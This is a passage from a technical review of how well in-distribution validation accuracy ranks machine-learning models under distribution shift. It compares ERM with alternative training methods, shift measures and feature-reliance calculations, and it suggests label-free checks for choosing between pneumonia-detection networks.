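Li and colleagues tested the selection explanation more directly by keeping the training methods the same and switching to their rebalanced validation sets. On Colored MNIST, IRM and VREx gained more from this change than ERM did. They found similar gains on DSprites, where the misleading feature is the vertical position of a simple shape, and on the CelebA beard task, where it is a hat. The table shows accuracy on the reversed domain.

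| Training method | DSprites, ordinary validation | DSprites, rebalanced | CelebA, ordinary validation | CelebA, rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 13.8 | 35.1 | 16.8 | 37.4 |
| CORAL | 13.8 | 28.8 | 17.7 | 47.3 |
| IRM | 14.5 | 50.1 | 20.4 | 47.4 |
| VREx | 13.8 | 52.3 | 19.2 | 46.8 |

The alternatives are at most 3.6 points ahead of ERM with ordinary validation, but IRM and VREx lead it by 9 to 17 points on both datasets when validation is rebalanced. Ordinary validation therefore obscured a real advantage, as the selection explanation predicts. The advantage is limited, since even the best of these scores are close to 50%.

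In the patient records of Zhang and colleagues, however, better validation data helped ERM slightly more than the alternatives. When the misleading feature was a copy of the label with 10% errors in training, selecting on the intermediate hospitals instead of the training regions raised ERM's AUC by 0.37 and the average AUC of the seven alternatives by 0.33. Ordinary selection had therefore been rejecting better ERM networks too, not hiding an advantage of the alternatives.

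### Comparisons from 2026

*Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) provides some of the clearest support for the selection explanation. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar features to altered versions of the same image and different features to different images. The researchers plotted the accuracy of every hyperparameter combination, averaged over five seeds. Validation selection excluded many combinations with high OOD accuracy for all the methods that try to correct for domain differences, but it hardly affected the standard method. At least some of these experiments use digits whose colours vary between domains, so the findings may resemble results on Colored MNIST more than results on ordinary photographs.

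In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, no alternative training objective significantly beat ERM overall under validation selection. ERM++, a refined version of ERM training, came closest, leading by 0.8 points in one of two test settings. Across the whole hyperparameter search, where selection plays no part, ERM++ beat plain ERM in 52.9% of runs, only slightly more than half and the highest rate of any alternative. This is more consistent with the methods being about equally good than with a large advantage hidden by validation selection, although a method could still win by a lot in a few rare settings.

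Zaveri measured how well validation ranks the settings of a single standard training method. For each of eight targets in VLCS and Office-Home, Zaveri trained networks with 64 settings and tested them all on the target. The average Spearman coefficient was 0.81 on VLCS and 0.94 on Office-Home, with an average regret of 0.94 points. The median candidate was 2.8 to 9.5 points below the best one, so the regret isn't low merely because the networks perform alike. On these two datasets, settings that do well on the training domains mostly do well on the target too, so a penalty that lowers validation accuracy probably won't improve target accuracy much. The experiment didn't include any penalized methods, however, so some could be exceptions.

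### Harder shifts

Results like Zaveri's are also what the benchmark explanation predicts, and Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue that ERM's lead is an artefact of datasets whose shifts don't punish spurious features. Li and colleagues' full method, which balances both the training batches and the validation set, shows how much the choice of dataset can matter:

| Dataset | ERM | Full balancing method | Difference |
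|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 | 84.8 | −0.7 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 65.7 | −0.8 |
| CelebA, beards | 52.0 | 66.1 | +14.1 |
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 71.2 | +19.7 |

On PACS and Office-Home alone, ERM looks slightly better than this method. The method has a large advantage only where the link between a spurious feature and the label reverses.

Even under a harder shift, the alternatives may not beat ERM. Zhang and colleagues found that the alternatives significantly outperformed ERM only when the spurious correlation was extreme, and even then did much worse than ERM trained without the misleading feature. With the 10% label copy, and with models selected on the intermediate hospitals, the best alternative reached an AUC of 0.733, compared with 0.871 for ERM on the original records. Better validation data recovered most of the loss, but a gap of about 0.14 remained.

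## What separates strong, weak and reversed rankings across the cases

Validation accuracy ranked the candidates almost perfectly in some of these experiments, barely at all in others, and backwards in a few. The table compares a selection of them. An asterisk marks a correlation that is not a Spearman coefficient between the ID and OOD accuracies of single models. A dagger marks a regret that is not the best candidate's accuracy minus the accuracy of the candidate chosen by validation. A dash means the study gives no figure.

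| Case | What varied in the pool | Range of ID accuracy | Shift | Correlation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues, CIFAR-10.2 | architecture, hyperparameters, amount of data | very wide | new photographs, same recipe | R² 0.997* | – |
| Zaveri, VLCS and Office-Home | 64 settings of one method | – | new source or style | 0.81 and 0.94 | 0.9 |
| Wenzel and colleagues, ten tasks | architecture, averaged over many networks | – | various | 0.33 to 1.00* | 0.5† |
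| Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, all chest X-rays | 1,800 networks of many kinds | – | new institution | 0.84 | – |
| Miller and colleagues, Camelyon17 | networks trained from scratch | – | new hospital | R² 0.40* | – |
| Koh and colleagues, Camelyon17 | random seed | standard deviation 0.1 | new hospital | – | 7.5† |
| McCoy and colleagues, HANS | random seed | 83.6 to 84.8 | a shortcut stops working | – | 27† |
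| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, TerraIncognita | 20 settings of ERM | – | new camera location | – | 5.5 |
| *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* | checkpoints of one run | – | new combinations | – | 9.3 |
| Nagarsekar and colleagues, Hydrophobic Core | 48 network settings | – | fitter proteins than in training | −0.10* (losses) | 2.3† (squared error) |
| Zech and colleagues, pneumonia | training data | 0.739 to 0.899 (AUC) | new hospital system | −1.00* (AUC) | 0.09† (AUC) |
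| Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 55,000 selected X-rays | the same 1,800 networks | – | part of the same target | −0.32 | – |
| Teney and colleagues, Waterbirds | seed, training length, method | about 10 points | rare backgrounds | falling, no figure | – |
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, Colored MNIST | 20 settings of IRM | – | colour link reverses | – | 55.1 |

Only the four unmarked coefficients are directly comparable. Camelyon17's R² of 0.40, for example, corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.63, so it looks worse here than it would on the same scale as the others. The 7.5 and 27 points are the expected regret of a random pick, and selecting by validation accuracy might or might not improve on that. The correlation of −1 for pneumonia comes from only five networks, which would fall in exactly reversed order by chance once in 120 times.

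The gaps in the table are also a problem. Only four of the fourteen rows include both a correlation and a regret, and only four include a figure for the range of ID accuracy, although that range affects every correlation.

### The kind of shift

The distinction between diversity shift and correlation shift seems an obvious way to sort these cases. To estimate both in *OoD-Bench*, Ye and colleagues train a network to tell from an image and its label whether the image comes from the training or the target data. Having the label lets the network use features whose link to the label differs between the two datasets. The network reduces each image to eight numbers, and they then estimate how densely the training and target images fill each region of this eight-dimensional space. Regions that only one dataset occupies count towards diversity shift. In regions that both occupy, differences in how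 often each label occurs count towards correlation shift.

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift | ERM's regret in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita | 0.92 | 0.00 | 5.5 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 | 1.4 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| Office-Home | 0.17 | 0.00 | −0.4 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 | 6.5 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.01 | 0.49 | – |
| CelebA (hair colour, linked to gender) | 0.02 | 0.29 | – |
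| NICO (animals and vehicles, linked to background) | 0.11 | 0.24 | – |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 0.06 | 0.21 | – |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | 0.06 | – |

The estimated diversity shift for Camelyon17 is 1.07, above the theoretical maximum of 1, and its error of 0.80 makes it too imprecise to be of much use.

Among the four datasets with mostly diversity shift, regret rises with the size of the shift. This makes sense, since ID accuracy is less relevant to images that look nothing like the training data. But four datasets would fall into this order by chance one time in 24.

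Correlation shift is a poor predictor of whether the ranking reverses. ImageNet-V2 has almost as much correlation shift as Colored MNIST, yet Miller and colleagues found a nearly perfect positive linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on ImageNet-V2. One reason is that correlation shift measures the absolute change in a feature's link to the label without accounting for how reliable the alternative features are. Suppose shape is right on 75% of images both in and out of distribution. If colour's reliability falls from 95% to 80%, colour remains the better feature and the models keep their order. If it falls from 85% to 70%, shape becomes the better feature and the order reverses, even though the correlation shift is 0.15 in both cases.

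The ImageNet estimates may also be wrong. ImageNet-V2 has only ten images per class, and taking absolute values turns sampling noise into apparent shift. ImageNet-R's low diversity shift is also odd, because the dataset is a collection of new styles. On Colored MNIST variants where the definition gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the method's estimates were 0.67, 0.48, 0.34 and 0.18, which are in the right order but somewhat low.

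The kind of shift seems to affect which training method does best. Ye and colleagues gave each method a point for every dataset on which it beat ERM by more than ERM's standard error, and subtracted a point for every one on which it trailed by more than that. On the datasets with mostly diversity shift, RSC (which hides the features a network relies on most) and MMD led with +2. On those with mostly correlation shift, VREx and group DRO led with +1, while RSC and MMD scored −1. No method beat ERM on both kinds of dataset. Across all 16 methods, the Spearman coefficient between the two sets of scores is about −0.1.

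These scores are crude. ERM's standard error on PACS rounds to zero, so CORAL earned a point there for scoring 81.6% against ERM's 81.5%. Ye and colleagues selected models with ordinary validation on PACS, Office-Home and TerraIncognita, but with target data on Colored MNIST and CelebA, because they expected models with high training-domain accuracy to have low target accuracy there. Some of the difference between the two groups of datasets may therefore come from the selection method.

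### When a non-causal feature still helps

A model that relies on a feature that doesn't cause the label can still be the better model in a new environment. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, work out when. In their example, an outcome Y has two causes, C₁ and C₂, but the data contain only C₂. They also contain X, which does not cause Y but depends on C₁:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise

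X = C₁ − C₂ + noise.

The two causes and two noise terms are independent normal variables with variance 1. In medicine, C₁ might be a patient's underlying condition and X a laboratory value that reflects it.

Zuo and Wang fit one predictor that uses only C₂ and another that uses C₂ and X, both by least squares on pooled training environments. New environments can shift the mean of C₁ or add noise to C₂ or X. The predictor without X then has the lower squared error exactly when

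var(X) − var(C₂) > [2 + (2 − b)(m − m₀)²] / b,

where b is the coefficient of X in the larger predictor, m is the mean of C₁ in the new environment and m₀ is its mean in training.

If the training environments are all alike, b is 0.5. If the mean of C₁ does not change, the right-hand side is 4. The left-hand side is 1 plus the variance of the noise in X, so leaving X out is better only if that variance exceeds 3, three times its training value. If the mean of C₁ also moves by 2, the variance must exceed 15, because X then carries useful information about the change.

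On the training distribution, the predictor with X has an expected error of 1.5, and the predictor without X has an expected error of 2. In-distribution error therefore ranks the two correctly until the noise variance triples, and in reverse after that. Knowing whether the feature is causal is not enough to tell which ranking will occur.

A pool of real models would contain intermediate degrees of reliance on X, as in the two-feature example for Camelyon17. For a predictor (1 + k)C₂ + kX, with noise of variance q in X, the expected error is

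(1 − k)² + qk² + 1.

| Reliance on X (k) | ID error (q = 1) | Target error, q = 2 | Target error, q = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.63 | 1.69 | 1.81 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.25 |

At q = 2, the two best predictors on ID data swap ranks on the target, but using X at its full training weight still beats ignoring it. The Spearman coefficient between ID and target error is 0.5. At q = 4, the coefficient is −0.5, and the best predictor on ID data is the worst of the three on the target.

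In real data, features whose relation to the outcome may be unstable can still improve out-of-distribution predictions. Zuo and Wang predicted hourly bike rentals from four weather measurements and tested on blocks of held-out days. Least squares with all four measurements had a mean squared error of 35.08. Invariant causal prediction, which keeps only features whose relation to the outcome is stable across days, kept none, so it predicted a constant and had an error of 47.44. This is consistent with the argument of Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues that ERM does well when a shift leaves useful correlations intact.

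### Skill, reliance and capacity

Under the same shift, out-of-distribution accuracy can rise with validation accuracy in one pool of models and fall with it in another. In the Colored MNIST calculation, the direction depended on whether the models differed mainly in skill or in their use of colour.

Something similar may happen with real images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues selected target images on which ordinary networks with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. On those same images, vision-language models with higher ID accuracy still tended to have higher OOD accuracy, with correlations of 0.84 on TerraIncognita and 1.00 on Camelyon17. These models were not trained specifically on the ID data, so they probably differed more in general skill than in how much they used that data's shortcuts. However, they may have seen some of the images during pretraining.

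Models can also differ in how well they extrapolate. In the Hydrophobic Core task, networks predict the fitness of protein variants, and every variant in the deployment data is fitter than the fittest one in training. Nagarsekar and colleagues found that the best network on deployment data typically had four times the width of the network selected by validation, about twice the learning rate and less regularization. The network selected by validation had a mean squared error of 22.92, compared with 20.58 for the best candidate. Ranking networks by their number of parameters worked better than ranking them by validation performance. The shift favoured larger, less constrained networks, an advantage that did not show up in the validation data and need not involve a spurious feature.

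### Broad pools and finalists

A team usually chooses among models near the top of the ID range, where the ranking is often least reliable. Range restriction and noise explain part of this. Another reason is that, in the error formula above, ID error hardly changes with reliance on X near the ID optimum, while target error can still change a lot. With q = 4, for example, raising k from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the ID error by only 0.02 but raises the target error by 0.25.

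The finalists' in-distribution ranking can therefore reverse out of distribution even if the two accuracies rise together across the broad pool, but only if the finalists differ mainly in how much they rely on an unstable feature. If they differ mainly in skill, or the feature stays stable, a small in-distribution lead still predicts better out-of-distribution accuracy.

*Medical Image Segmentation* reports a mild mismatch between in-domain and OOD performance on breast images. The experiment varied the rank of LoRA, a small trainable addition to a pretrained model. In-domain performance rose steadily with rank, but OOD performance did not.

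### Whole targets and parts of them

On chest X-rays, the correlation changes sign depending on which images are used as the target. In the subsets that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues selected, the Pearson coefficient rises from −0.46 for 55,000 images to −0.02 for 60,000 and 0.46 for 65,000.

The drop in accuracy on such subsets varies by dataset. Some models score near or below chance on the selected TerraIncognita images, while all models stay above chance on those from Camelyon17.

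A team with several targets needs to decide how to combine the results. In *Medical Image Segmentation*, the setting chosen by validation was not the best on at least one target in five of six searches. Choosing the best setting on every target gets harder as targets are added. If validation has a 70% chance of doing so on each target, independently, it succeeds on both of two targets 49% of the time and on all of four 24%. Average regret over the targets is a more useful measure unless the model has to be the best on every target.

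### What a team can check without target labels

The team with fifty pneumonia networks can't estimate the correlation shift at the third hospital, because the *OoD-Bench* method needs target labels. But it can check whether its leading ID accuracies really differ. When two networks share a validation set, only the images that one gets right and the other wrong affect their order. Suppose A alone is right on 30 of 2,000 images and B alone on 18. A leads by 0.6 points, with a standard error of about

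√(30 + 18) / 2000 = 0.0035,

or 0.35 points. Several X-rays of the same patient would make the true error larger. A lead this small is weak evidence that A is better even at the training hospitals, so the team should treat the two as nearly tied.

A large lead in ID validation accuracy establishes only that a network is better on ID data. On Colored MNIST, the network with the higher ID accuracy performs worse on the target distribution.

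Next, the team can run all fifty networks on unlabelled X-rays from the third hospital and count how often each one disagrees with A, the network it plans to deploy. B can beat A only on images where their answers differ, so

accuracy of B − accuracy of A ≤ share of images on which A and B disagree.

Apart from sampling error, the regret of choosing A is therefore at most the largest disagreement between A and any other candidate. If that disagreement is 2%, the team can choose A knowing that no other candidate is much more accurate, but if it is 20%, the regret could be anywhere from 0 to 20 points. Networks with equal ID accuracy that disagree much more at the new hospital than on validation images have probably learned different features.

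Disagreement between networks doesn't show which one is right. Low disagreement doesn't imply high accuracy either, since fifty networks that relied on the same hospital token could make the same errors.

Measurements of the networks themselves are a less promising way to break ties. Nagarsekar and colleagues tested one based on the average squared size of a network's internal activations. On Hydrophobic Core, networks chosen this way made predictions that had a rank correlation of 0.303 with true fitness, compared with 0.320 for networks chosen by validation and 0.312 for networks chosen at random. On the other protein task, the typical network chosen this way had 99.8% of its units switched off and gave nearly the same answer for every protein. Checking for such collapsed networks requires no labels and is worth doing before any other comparison.

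If the team knows of a possible shortcut, it can measure how well that feature alone predicts the label in the training data, then score each network on validation images where the feature predicts the wrong label. If the ranking changes, the right choice depends on how the feature relates to pneumonia at the new hospital. Unlabelled X-rays can show how common the tokens are there, but not this relationship.

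This test covers only shortcuts that someone has thought of. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues point out that AI systems can predict a patient's race from chest X-rays using features that people have so far been unable to see.

Even a complete list of features would not always be enough. Zuo and Wang compare two environments in which X becomes more variable by the same amount. The extra variation comes from the unobserved cause C₁ in the first environment and from noise in X in the second. The distribution of C₂ and X is identical in both, so they cannot be distinguished using any amount of unlabelled data. With b = 0.5 and an extra variance of 4, the predictor that uses X has an expected error of 2.5 in both environments. The predictor that ignores X has an expected error of 6 in the first and 2 in the second. Choosing the better predictor requires knowledge from outside the data, such as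 whether the new hospital has sicker patients or a less precise laboratory.
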